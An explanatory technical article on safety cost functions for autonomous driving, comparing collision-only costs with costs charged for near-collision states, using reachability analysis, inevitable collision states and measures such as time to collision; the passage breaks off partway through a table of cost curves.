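# Safety cost functions for autonomous driving: charging for near-collision states before a collision happens

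## What a safety cost is and why it may start before the crash

In autonomous driving, a safety cost function assigns a number to each situation a vehicle can be in, with zero for harmless situations and higher numbers for dangerous ones. Planning software generates candidate manoeuvres for the next few seconds, adds up the cost along each, and picks one that has a low total cost and still makes progress. Learning software drives repeatedly, mostly in simulation, and adjusts its behaviour until its total cost is acceptably low.

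A crash is the obvious event to charge for, but many designers start the charge earlier, when the car may soon hit something. Researchers disagree about whether this is a sensible precaution or a misunderstanding of what a cost is for.

### One car and one obstacle

In this example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a vehicle stopped in its lane. The car can brake at 8 m/s² without delay but cannot steer away.

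The *state* is the information needed to predict what happens next, which here is the gap and the car's speed. An *action* is what the system does at one step, such as braking at some strength or holding speed. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, for example "brake fully once the gap falls to 20 m". A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that results from following a policy. Under the example policy, the car holds 15 m/s until the gap is 20 m, then brakes and stops about 6 m short of the obstacle.

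At each step, the designer scores what happened. The *reward* is a number for what the designer wants more of, typically progress and comfort. The *safety cost* is a separate, non-negative number for danger. Not everyone separates the two. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers in planning and control often combine everything, including progress, into a single cost, which amounts to a reward with the sign reversed.

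Most learning systems also apply a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies any reward or cost t steps ahead by γᵗ. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) uses a γ of 0.975 and steps of a quarter of a second in its driving experiments. If the car is 40 m away and never brakes, it collides in roughly eleven steps, and that collision counts for about three quarters of an immediate one.

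The *safety goal* is the rule the system must not break, here "do not hit another road user". A state that breaks it is a *violating state*. A *collision-only cost* is positive in violating states and zero everywhere else. The driving task in *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for comparing learning methods, uses almost this kind of cost, which the car incurs only if it hits something or leaves the road.

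Braking from speed v at rate a takes a distance of v²/(2a), so this car needs 225/16 ≈ 14.1 m to stop. Two simple measures describe its situation before it gets that close. *Time to collision* (TTC) is the time until contact if nobody changes speed or course, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. *Required deceleration* is the constant braking that would just avoid contact, which is v² divided by twice the gap.

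| Gap | TTC | Required deceleration | Can the car still stop? | Collision-only cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 2.7 s | 2.8 m/s² | Yes, with moderate braking | 0 |
| 20 m | 1.3 s | 5.6 m/s² | Yes, with hard braking | 0 |
| 10 m | 0.67 s | 11.25 m/s² | No | 0 |

At 10 m the car would have to brake at 11.25 m/s² to stop in time, but it can brake at only 8 m/s². Every available action leads to contact, so this is an *unavoidable-collision state*. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such a state "irrecoverable" and give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but can no longer stop in time. The term *near-collision state* is broader and covers any state without contact that the designer counts as dangerous, whether or not the car can still avoid a collision. Any designer would include the 10 m state, and a strict one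 would also include the 20 m state.

The column of zeros shows only the collision-only cost at each instant. That cost is zero at 10 m, but every trajectory that starts there ends in the collision about a second later, and the trajectory's total cost includes it. A system that could calculate expected total cost perfectly would therefore treat 10 m as very bad even without an early charge. The case for charging early rests mostly on real systems estimating that total poorly.

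### Reward and cost in one problem

The standard way to keep danger separate from progress is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a paper on training policies under such constraints, defines it as an ordinary decision problem with one or more extra cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost c and limit d, the task is to find the policy that will

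maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] while keeping E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, and E is the average over the trajectories the policy produces. The *cost limit* d rules out every policy whose expected total cost exceeds it, and the best remaining policy is the one with the most reward.

Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the drive, and ignore discounting. The expected total cost is then the probability of a collision per drive, so a limit of d = 0.001 allows one collision in a thousand drives. If the designer also assigns a cost to driving too close, the expected total no longer equals that probability, because many tight gaps can add as much cost as one crash.

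The definition doesn't specify when the cost should begin, and published designs differ widely. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), which combines a planner with a learned policy, allows the cost to be either a yes/no indicator or a physical quantity. One cost suggested in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Behavior Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2023) is zero while other vehicles are beyond a threshold distance, rises as they get closer, and becomes infinite at contact. *BAP-SRL* (2026), a method for planning at intersections, keeps a yes/no collision cost and adds a continuous one based on the estimated probability of a collision and a second risk factor. The stated purpose of the continuous cost is to guide the learner before any collision occurs.

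### Reasons to charge before contact

Competent drivers rarely crash, so a cost that counts only collisions is almost always zero. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo's robotaxis, or one per 780,000 miles. These were crashes probably serious enough to require a police report. Waymo puts its rate of crashes with serious injury or worse at 0.01 per million miles, or about one per 100 million miles.

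Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that when crashes are this rare, random noise swamps the signal a learner gets from them. They add that more crash records alone would not be enough, because the learner also needs near misses to find out what separates an escape from a crash.

A cost for near-collisions matters more as the policy improves. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) bases its cost on distance to other vehicles because collisions are rare in short simulations while close approaches are common. Yet the unprotected policy in those experiments had an average collision rate of about 0.08, which is not rare. A policy early in training crashes often enough in a simulator to learn from it, and crashes become scarce only after the policy has improved.

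Thomas and colleagues observe that a learner without a model of how the world responds to its actions typically has to commit some violations before it can learn to avoid them. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that the learner may later forget what those violations taught it. Their neural networks trained on a store of recent experience. Once a policy stopped having catastrophes, the old ones dropped out of the store, the network's estimates drifted, and the policy went back to its old mistakes. They imagine a self-driving car that must hit a few pedestrians every so often to remember that it should not. As a remedy, they used a second network to estimate the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps, and penalized the learner in proportion to that probability before any catastrophe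 happened. They tested this on toy problems and Atari games, not on cars. Crashes in a driving simulator injure nobody, so the ethical objection to learning from crashes applies mainly to real roads, but forgetting can happen in both settings.

A learner can train on recorded drives without causing new crashes, but a single cost at the end of a drive may teach it little about the danger in earlier states. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) trained a learner on 5,000 simulated highway drives. An automatic checker marked the first unsafe moment in a drive and cut the recording there. When that mark was the only cost, the learner's estimate of future cost stayed near zero even in states where the car was already dangerously close to others.

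The researchers then trained a network to predict, from the drive so far, whether it would end in a mark, and charged each step for the rise in that prediction. Violations fell about fivefold across the highway task and a robot-arm task. A highway violation meant coming within 0.2 distance units of another vehicle, so the figure is not a count of crashes.

The method's costs along any drive add up to exactly the original cost, so in theory the best policy stays the same. If a drive comes close to a collision but avoids it, the costs added for the danger must therefore cancel out. They rise as the danger grows and turn negative as it passes. An ordinary near-collision cost does not turn negative afterward, so the near miss still adds to the total.

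A planner that charges only for contact can brake too late. Suppose the planner for the car at 15 m/s looks one second ahead and replans every half second. At 20 m from the stopped vehicle, holding speed has zero cost because the car would cover only 15 m in the next second. Holding speed also makes the most progress, so the planner chooses it. Half a second later the gap is 12.5 m, less than the 14.1 m the car needs to stop. Full braking still has zero cost, because the car would cover only 11 m in the next second. The car brakes and hits the stopped vehicle 1.25 s later at 5 m/s. A charge on any state that requires more than 5 m/s² of braking would have penalized holding speed while the car still had room to stop.

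A longer planning horizon would also have worked. Thomas and colleagues note that a car never has to plan further ahead than the time it needs to stop, here 1.9 s, to foresee a collision and avoid it if it can. With that horizon, the planner at 20 m would predict that waiting half a second leads to contact whatever it does next. But prediction errors feed into later predictions and grow. An early charge can therefore substitute for looking further ahead, and it is most useful when the horizon is short or the predictions are unreliable.

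*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a cost that stays at zero while the car is in a state from which, by the paper's estimate, it can still remain safe, and rises once the car leaves that set of states. The paper compares this with a cost based only on whether the car currently overlaps the obstacle and whether it is currently stable. In simulation on a slippery road, with a stationary obstacle 40 m along and steering allowed, the car avoided the obstacle in every run with either cost. With the forward-looking cost, it also got safely past and reached its target every time, against 70% of the time with the other. In this test, applying the cost earlier made no difference to the number of collisions but helped the car recover after avoiding the obstacle.

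### The case for charging only for outcomes

Knox and colleagues put the opposing view most fully, taking it from the standard textbooks on artificial intelligence and reinforcement learning and condensing it to a rule: "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." Under this rule, the reward should measure collisions rather than encourage a large gap, which is a way to avoid them. Of 19 published driving systems they reviewed, 13 included this kind of guidance in the reward, and one of those rewarded the car for increasing its distance from other vehicles.

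They worry that an optimiser will follow usually sound advice even when it is wrong. In their example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. A crude early safety cost would cause a similar problem in the running example. If every state within 20 m of a stopped vehicle has a cost, the car is also penalised for creeping up to a queue at 2 m/s, even though it could stop in a quarter of a metre.

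Giving up one real outcome, such as a little fuel, can leave everyone better off if it brings another, such as a lower risk of collision, but not if it only brings a better score on a piece of advice. Knox and colleagues accept extra rewards as a teaching aid (*reward shaping*), provided the designer defines them separately from the true objective and uses a method known to be safe.

Li and colleagues tried costs based on time to collision (TTC) and on a risk field, a map of danger around the car. Learning sped up at first, but the final policies were worse than those trained with a plain cost of 10 for a collision, for leaving the road or the route, or for driving on the wrong side. They suspect that such measures capture only some kinds of potential collision and so narrow what the learner tries. They report this briefly, as practical experience, so it deserves less weight than a controlled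 comparison. They also trained in 128 simulated environments at once, where crashes are harmless and plentiful, which is about the least favourable setting for a cost that starts before a collision.

The objection does not apply equally to all near-collision states. At 10 m the car can no longer avoid a collision and can only change how hard it hits. A charge there records the collision a moment early, so it is hard to call it advice. At 20 m the car can still stop with room to spare, so a charge there is advice about how to drive. Unfortunately, the charge at 10 m may also be less useful. Lipton and colleagues found that their penalty seemed not to help when it covered only states from which catastrophe was already inevitable. It worked better when it reached far enough back for the learner to encounter danger at a safe distance and correct its course.

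## Telling an avoidable danger from an unavoidable collision

The 10 m and 20 m states in the running example both count as near-collisions, but the car can still escape only from the 20 m state. Dividing near-collision states by whether the car can still escape gives four classes, shown here for the car when it is travelling at 15 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² but cannot steer.

| Class | Meaning | Gap in the example |
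|---|---|---|
| Violating | The car is in contact with something | 0 |
| Unavoidable collision | No contact yet, but every course of action leads to it | Under 14.1 m |
| Dangerous but recoverable | Some course of action avoids contact, but the designer counts the state as dangerous | 14.1 to 22.5 m |
| Safe | Some course of action avoids contact, and the designer sees no danger | Over 22.5 m |

The designer chooses the 22.5 m limit. At that gap the car needs 5 m/s² of braking, and a designer who already considers 3 m/s² dangerous would set the limit at 37.5 m. The 14.1 m limit follows from the car's speed and brakes, so the designer has to calculate it and may get it wrong.

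German law distinguishes avoidable from unavoidable damage. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act that requires automated cars to have an accident-prevention system. The system must avoid and reduce damage, and put human life first when some damage is unavoidable. Someone therefore has to establish whether the damage was unavoidable. A system that wrongly classes a collision as unavoidable may prepare for impact when it could still escape, while the opposite error leaves it less time to prepare.

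### The definition of an inevitable collision state

The usual definition comes from Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*. A robot is in an inevitable collision state if a collision eventually occurs no matter what trajectory the robot follows. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, write this in symbols. A state is an inevitable collision state if and only if

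∀ũ ∈ Ũ, ∃t, ∃Bᵢ : A(ũ(t)) ∩ Bᵢ(t) ≠ ∅.

Here ũ is a complete sequence of actions from now on, and Ũ contains every sequence the vehicle could carry out. A is the space the vehicle occupies, and Bᵢ is the space obstacle i occupies. In words, whichever action sequence the vehicle carries out, it will overlap some obstacle at some time.

A collision is inevitable if every sequence of controls leads to one, even if the time and the obstacle differ from one sequence to another. For example, a car might hit a stopped vehicle if it brakes, or a lorry in the next lane two seconds later if it swerves. The car could avoid either obstacle if the other weren't there, so a program that checks them one at a time would miss that a collision is inevitable.

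A program can prove that a state is recoverable by finding one action sequence that avoids contact, but to prove that a collision is inevitable, it must rule out infinitely many sequences. Practical checkers try a finite list of manoeuvres. As Althoff and colleagues point out, such a checker may report an inevitable collision only because the escape was not on its list, but it never labels a state recoverable when a collision is inevitable. It errs only on the side of caution, provided its forecast of the obstacles is right.

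The definition also has no time limit. For a car, the check can end once the car and everything around it have stopped. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so Lim, Achermann and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles*, end each flight path in a circular holding pattern. If one lap is clear of terrain, so are all the later ones. LaValle's textbook gives a borderline case in *The region of inevitable collision*, where a car with no reverse gear has entered a dead-end alley. The car can never leave, but it can stop without hitting anything, so it is not in an inevitable collision state.

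### How the boundary moves

A car at speed v whose brakes act after a delay δ and then slow it at a constant rate a needs vδ + v²/(2a) metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle is closer than that and the car cannot steer, the car is in an unavoidable-collision state. The table applies this to the car at 15 m/s.

| Conditions | Boundary | Is 20 m recoverable? |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road, no delay | 14.1 m | Yes |
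| Dry road, 0.5 s delay | 21.6 m | No |
| Wet road (braking at 6 m/s²), no delay | 18.8 m | Yes, barely |
| Wet road, 0.5 s delay | 26.3 m | No |
| Dry road, no delay, room to move 2 m sideways | 10.6 m | Yes |

The half-second delay alone changes the 20 m state from recoverable to unavoidable. A designer who leaves the delay out of the model will classify some unavoidable collisions as avoidable. Speed matters even more, because without a delay the boundary grows with the square of speed, reaching 56 m at 30 m/s on a dry road.

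The last row assumes that the car accelerates sideways at 8 m/s² and has to move 2 m to clear the obstacle. That takes √(2 × 2/8) ≈ 0.71 s, during which the car covers 10.6 m. The calculation leaves out the time needed to turn the wheels and straighten up again.

Low friction lengthens braking more than it lengthens a swerve. On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, roughly packed snow, the tyres can accelerate the car at up to about 2.9 m/s² in any direction. Stopping from 15 m/s then takes about 38 m, but the same 2 m swerve takes only about 17.5 m. A safety cost based on braking distance alone would treat a collision as unavoidable in many states on such a road where the car could steer round the obstacle.

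### What other road users might do

A stopped vehicle has only one possible future motion, but a moving vehicle has several. Suppose two vehicles are both moving at 15 m/s, 5 m apart, and the follower's brakes take 0.5 s to act. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the follower needs 7.5 m more than the leader to stop, even if it brakes equally hard, so it cannot avoid a collision. If the leader holds its speed, there is no collision.

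Whether this state counts as recoverable depends on what the designer assumes the lead car will do. Under the worst-case assumption, the lead car brakes now and the collision is unavoidable. If the designer instead assumes that the lead car will hold its speed, the state is recoverable. If the lead car has a 1% chance of braking hard and otherwise holds its speed, the collision probability is 1% even with the best response.

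Worst-case definitions also quantify over the other road user's actions, and the order of the quantifiers matters again. For example, a car may be going too fast to stop behind a cyclist who might drift left or right, but still be able to pass on either side. The cyclist can't block both sides with a single move, so the car can escape if it sees the move before it commits to a side. If the car must commit first, the cyclist could drift to the side it has picked. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a state unsafe if one behaviour of the other vehicle defeats every policy of the car, so by that wording the car in the example is safe. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) calls a state unsafe if every course of action has some disturbance that defeats it, which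 would make the same state unsafe.

Worst-case reasoning can make every state count as unsafe. Bautin, Martinez and Fraichard, in *Inevitable Collision States: a Probabilistic Perspective*, describe a robot that models each obstacle as a disc growing in all directions, because the obstacle might move anywhere. The discs eventually cover everything, so every state becomes an inevitable collision state. Other researchers argue on similar grounds that absolute safety is impossible in traffic.

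Predicting how another driver will behave can narrow the range of actions that a worst-case analysis has to cover. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (2020) sorts human driving into six modes, because a car turning left, for example, is unlikely to swing suddenly to the right. Each mode has its own limits on acceleration and steering, and therefore a smaller unsafe set. The program stores six tables, one for each mode, and switches between them as the prediction changes. This makes the safety guarantee probabilistic, because a driver who leaves the predicted mode can make a collision unavoidable from a state that was classed as recoverable.

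Probabilistic definitions give each state a collision probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. Bautin and colleagues use the probability that remains under the best available action sequence. Althoff and colleagues define a similar "probabilistic collision state", whose value is 1 exactly when the state is an inevitable collision state. They also distinguish people who ignore the robot from people who step aside for it. They assume nobody is hostile, so the collision probability is never higher for people who step aside than for people who ignore the robot. However, their formula counts only the most dangerous obstacle in each time interval, so in a crowd it gives a lower bound on the risk.

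These probabilities are only as accurate as the forecasts they are based on. Wang and colleagues simulated a car at 30 m/s while a vehicle at 27 m/s cut in ahead of it without a crash. At the most critical moment, an older forecasting method gave a collision probability above 40%. Their own neural network gave 16%, which fell to 3% when the program adjusted its confidence in the network based on the accuracy of recent forecasts. When they slowed the other vehicle to 25 m/s, the two collided. About 2.6 s before that crash, the older method gave a probability of roughly 5%, while the confidence-adjusted method gave nearly 20%.

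### Working backward from contact

In the simple example, one formula gives the boundary. With steering and a second moving vehicle, there is usually no such formula, so engineers compute the boundary by *backward reachability*. They start with the set of violating states, add every state from which all available actions lead into the set within one time step, and repeat with the enlarged set. The result is the *backward reachable tube*, which contains every state from which the car cannot avoid a collision within the time considered.

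For the braking car, the edge of the tube can be traced backward in time from the state where the car has just come to rest against the obstacle, with zero speed and zero gap. Half a second before stopping, a car braking at 8 m/s² was moving at 4 m/s with 1 m to go. One second before stopping, it was moving at 8 m/s with 4 m to go, and at 1.9 s the edge reaches 15 m/s and 14.1 m. Stopping the calculation too soon leaves states out of the tube. With a horizon of one second, the tube at 15 m/s would reach only to 11 m, the distance the car travels from that speed in one second of full braking.

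*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the same set together with a measure of how far inside or outside it each state lies. It needs a safety margin h(x) that is positive when the car is clear of obstacles and negative on overlap. In the example h is simply the gap. The *value function*, as *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) defines it, is the smallest margin along the trajectory under the best control:

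V(x) = max over controls of [ min over time of h ].

From 20 m, full braking stops the car 5.9 m short of the obstacle, so V = 5.9. From 14.1 m, V = 0. From 10 m, V = −4.1, because the car would stop 4.1 m past the point of contact if the obstacle were not there. A state is recoverable exactly when V is not negative. The value function depends only on the worst moment of a trajectory, whereas the total cost in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a sum over all moments.

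To find V, a program needs only to look one step ahead at a time:

V(x) = min{ h(x), max over actions of V(next state) }.

The value of a state is therefore the lower of its present margin and the best value the car can reach in the next step. To account for other road users, the program assumes they take the worst action available to them at each step. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes this as a zero-sum game in which the controller maximizes the smallest margin and the disturbance minimizes it. In continuous time, the one-step rule becomes a partial differential equation, which gives the method its name.

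The standard way to solve the equation is to divide the states into a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of quantities describing a state. With 50 values for each, two quantities give 2,500 grid points, five give about 300 million and seven give nearly 800 billion. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) puts the practical limit at about five quantities. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2020) needed seven to describe one automated car relative to one human-driven car, and describes this as a compromise between realism and grid size. According to Wang and colleagues, that calculation took about 70 hours on an eight-core processor.

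An engineer can do the calculation in advance and store the answers. Wang and colleagues used a grid of over five million states, each described by five quantities, and looking up a state took a few milliseconds. They first check whether the other vehicle is inside the stored unsafe set, and estimate a collision probability only if it is. This estimate takes 30 to 50 ms, assuming a powerful graphics processor. In the simulated cut-in that ended in a crash, the stored set flagged danger 3 s before the crash, when the estimated probability was still below their 5% alarm level.

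A stored table of this kind is too cautious in that it assumes the other driver will do whatever is most likely to cause a crash, which, as Wang and colleagues say, is not how drivers normally interact. It is also not cautious enough, because a table for two vehicles cannot represent a car that is trapped between a stopped vehicle and a lorry but could avoid either one alone.

Forward calculations are even more cautious than backward ones. They find every place the vehicles could reach and flag any overlap, without allowing for the car's reactions. When Wang and colleagues compared the two methods for cars at 30 and 28 m/s, the backward method's unsafe area lay entirely inside the forward method's.

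Another approach is to train a neural network to estimate V. This avoids the grid, but the network can overestimate or underestimate V. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, warn that a single network trained for many arrangements of obstacles can mark unsafe states as safe in rare arrangements, without any sign of the mistake. Their method searches for such mistakes during training and expands the estimated safe set towards the true one only from the inside.

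### Invariably safe sets and the time left to react

A planner can look for states it can prove safe instead of computing which states make a collision unavoidable. In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek and Althoff call a state *invariably safe* if the car can avoid collisions indefinitely from there. They start with one case that is safe under traffic rules, standing still behind a stopped vehicle, and work backward. A state is also safe if the car can get from it to a safe state without a collision.

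Computing the full set is expensive, so they settle for part of it. A state qualifies if the car has room to brake behind the vehicle in front, even if that vehicle brakes fully, or if it has room to swerve into a free lane. The braking distance is

δv + v²/(2a) − v₁²/(2a₁),

where v₁ and a₁ are the speed and maximum braking of the vehicle ahead. The swerving distance comes from the time needed to cross into the next lane. With the values from their motorway example (braking and sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², delays of 0.3 s for braking and 0.1 s for steering, a 3.75 m lane change), a car at 15 m/s needs 18.6 m to brake behind a stopped vehicle and 16.0 m to swerve round it. At 16 m it is therefore invariably safe if the next lane is free, but not if it has to brake.

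The computing time grows only linearly with the number of road users. In an urban scene with four other vehicles, the calculation and the check of a final state took less than 0.3 ms on a 1.4 GHz processor. Pek and Althoff then used reachability analysis to compute an outer limit beyond which no escape can exist, which took about one second for each position along the road. The two boundaries were never more than 3.1 m apart, and the true one lies between them.

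They also planned two overtaking manoeuvres in this scene, each 3.5 s long and free of collisions. One ended at 10.3 m/s, inside the invariably safe set, and the car could still stop behind the next vehicle. The other ended at 11.1 m/s, outside the set, and the car could no longer stop behind that vehicle. A collision-only cost over those 3.5 s would have been zero for both manoeuvres.

The same set gives the *time to react*, which is how long the car can stay on its present course and still be sure of an escape. In the running example, the braking car has a time to collision (TTC) of 1.3 s when it is 20 m from the stopped vehicle, but it reaches the 14.1 m boundary after only 0.4 s. Pek and Althoff give a more extreme example, in which a vehicle travelling at 13.5 m/s cuts in 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s. The car's time to react is 0.15 s. At constant speeds, the two would not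 collide for about 1.8 s, so a TTC threshold of 1.5 s would not yet have been triggered.

A state outside the invariably safe set may still be recoverable, because the calculation leaves out manoeuvres that combine braking with steering. Pek and Althoff note that the last possible escape has to combine them. A cost function that penalises every state not proven safe would therefore penalise some avoidable dangers, while one that penalises only states proven to lead to a collision would miss some unavoidable collisions. The calculation also assumes that other road users obey certain rules, such as not accelerating while being overtaken. If someone breaks the rules by cutting in or running into the back of the car, a collision can follow even from an "invariably safe" state. Pek and Althoff respond that the automated car would then not be to blame.

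### A learned safety set used as a cost

Jiang and colleagues, whose results on avoiding a stationary obstacle appeared earlier, show how to turn such a boundary into a cost. Their value function has six inputs: the car's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turning, and the obstacle's relative position (two numbers) and heading. They count a state as a violation if the car overlaps the obstacle or becomes unstable, as at the start of a spin. A single function h combines the two conditions. Its sign is opposite to that of the margin above, so positive values indicate a violation.

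Five professional drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs in a production car. After mirroring and shifting the recordings, the researchers had about 4.4 million samples, and about 35% of the trajectories were collisions. They trained a network on the one-step rule, using the target

(1 − γ) h(x) + γ max{ h(x), V(next state) },

with γ = 0.99. The small weight on the present value of h makes the repeated updates settle on a single answer.

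The learned V only approximates the formal definition. The definition assumes the worst disturbance at every step, but the training target uses whatever happened next in the recordings. The definition also assumes the best possible control, while training gives more weight to the safer recorded actions without relying only on the safest. V probably overstates the danger where drivers seldom made the best manoeuvre.

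The safety cost is V divided by a positive constant ε and clipped to lie between 0 and 1:

c = clip(V/ε, 0, 1).

Outside the estimated safe set, the cost rises linearly until V = ε and then stays at 1. Unlike a yes/no cost, it lets the learner distinguish a slight breach from a severe one. The CMDP limited the expected discounted total cost to 1.0, which a single immediate step at full cost would use up. The policy controlled only the steering, while a separate controller regulated the speed.

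The earlier simulated comparison also included a third version, which adjusts the weight on the cost during training in a simpler way. The other two use a *PID controller*, which reacts to the size, history and trend of the excess cost. The table gives averages over ten random seeds.

| Cost and weight adjustment | No collision | Reached the target | Highest V | Mean steering angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
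| Forward-looking cost, PID | 100% | 100% | −0.019 | 0.093 rad |
| Present-state cost, PID | 100% | 70% | −0.001 | 0.103 rad |
| Forward-looking cost, simpler adjustment | 100% | 90% | −0.017 | 0.115 rad |

The method of adjusting the weight seems to have helped too, though with only ten seeds the difference between 90% and 100% may reflect a single run. The highest value of V is a weak measure of success because two of the three versions trained on V. All three had a fixed penalty for collisions in the reward, which may explain why none hit the obstacle.

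If V were exact, this cost would be zero in every dangerous but recoverable state and would start only once a violation was unavoidable. The penalty that seemed not to help Lipton and colleagues also started that late. Jiang and colleagues may have gotten a better result because their violations include instability, which a car can survive and recover from, or because an overstated V starts the cost a little early. They did not test either explanation.

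They also drove the trained policy in a real car at about 15 m/s on a slippery surface, with electronic stability control switched off, and compared it with a conventional planner with a tracking controller. Both avoided the obstacle. The learned policy had a peak sideways speed of 0.67 m/s and a peak steering angle of 5.0°, compared with 1.24 m/s and 11.3° for the conventional system. The two systems differed in far more than their safety cost, so the comparison cannot show how much that cost contributed. The tests also used only one stationary obstacle on a straight road, so they did not cover the hardest part of the definition, which is what other road users will do.

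## Measuring closeness to a collision and turning it into a cost

Jiang and colleagues needed hundreds of test drives and a trained network to estimate how close a car was to the point where it could no longer avoid a collision. Most designers instead use a measure that can be computed from positions and speeds in a line or two of code, then convert it to a cost with a function. Every such measure leaves something out, so some dangerous states are assigned zero cost.

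### Six measures and what they miss

The table applies each measure to two situations. In the first, the car from the running example is moving at 15 m/s, 20 m from a stopped vehicle. In the second, it is following another car at a gap of 2 m, and both are moving at 15 m/s.

| Measure | Formula | 20 m from a stopped vehicle | 2 m behind a car at equal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Gap | 20 m | 2 m |
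| Time headway | Gap ÷ own speed | 1.3 s | 0.13 s |
| Time to collision (TTC) | Gap ÷ closing speed | 1.3 s | Infinite |
| Required deceleration | Closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap) | 5.6 m/s² | 0 |
| Post-encroachment time | Time between one road user leaving a shared spot and the next arriving | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Collision probability | Chance that the two vehicles overlap, given a forecast | Depends on the forecast | Depends on the forecast |

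A 2 m gap at 54 km/h is dangerous, since even 5 m was too little in the earlier example of a leader that brakes hard. But until the leader brakes, the closing speed is zero, so TTC is infinite and the required deceleration is zero. Headway depends on the gap and the follower's own speed, so it flags the danger before the leader brakes.

Headway ignores the other vehicle's speed, so being 20 m behind a car doing 15 m/s scores the same as being 20 m behind a stopped one. Distance ignores both vehicles' speeds, so it treats a 2 m gap in a parking queue like a 2 m gap on a motorway. The result also depends on where a program measures from, since two 5 m cars with 2 m between their bumpers are 7 m apart at their centres.

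Time to collision (TTC) and required deceleration both need an estimate of the other vehicle's speed, and both assume that this speed stays constant. Required deceleration equals closing speed divided by twice the TTC, so at the same TTC, a car that is closing faster must brake harder. For example, a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s from 20 m away has a TTC of 1.3 s and needs 5.6 m/s² of braking. A car approaching at 5 m/s from 6.7 m away has the same TTC but needs only 1.9 m/s². Required deceleration therefore better indicates whether the car can stop, although it leaves out reaction delay, steering and grip.

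Post-encroachment time applies to crossing paths. If a cyclist clears a crossing point half a second before a car reaches it, the value is 0.5 s. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a reward based on a similar measure, the time between the automated car leaving a conflict area and another vehicle arriving there. The exact post-encroachment time is known only once both road users have passed, so a planner has to forecast it. The value can also be high after an emergency, because a driver who brakes violently to let the cyclist through may arrive several seconds later.

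Collision probability covers any direction of approach. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, define it for a given moment as

P = ∫_A p(y) dy.

Here y is the other vehicle's position and heading, p is the forecast probability density over those values, and A is the set of values at which the two vehicles overlap. Speed affects the result only through the forecast, so a scrape and a violent crash count the same.

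Programs usually estimate this integral by drawing random positions from the forecast and counting overlaps. If the true probability is 1%, a hundred draws find no collision about 37% of the time. The estimate also changes from one set of draws to the next, so a plan close to the permitted risk may be allowed one moment and forbidden the next. Tolksdorf and colleagues avoid both problems by covering each vehicle with circles and calculating the probability that the circles overlap, which for a given forecast is never lower than the true value. This method causes some false alarms. Two circles that cover a car 5 m long and 2 m wide extend 0.6 m past each side, so two cars passing with less than 1.2 m between them can count as colliding.

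*REAP* (2026), a system that learns to park, penalises collisions predicted along the car's upcoming motion. It also adds a softer penalty for closeness to obstacles, because a policy trained with only the collision penalty may still learn to drive very near them.

### The curve from measure to cost

The simplest curve is a step, which is zero above the threshold and 1 below it. A linear ramp rises from zero at the threshold to 1 at contact. A curve such as 1 divided by TTC rises faster as the car gets closer and needs no threshold. The fourth kind multiplies an estimated probability of collision by the harm the collision would do.

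The table applies these curves to the running example, with a TTC threshold of 1.5 s where one is needed. The last row uses the formulas in *BAP-SRL*, where the probability is (1 − TTC/1.5)² and the harm is the car's change of speed in a crash with a vehicle of equal mass. The last two columns give the cost half a second after the 20 m state, depending on what the car did.

| Curve | 40 m | 20 m | 10 m | From 20 m, after holding speed | From 20 m, after full braking |
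|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear ramp | 0 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
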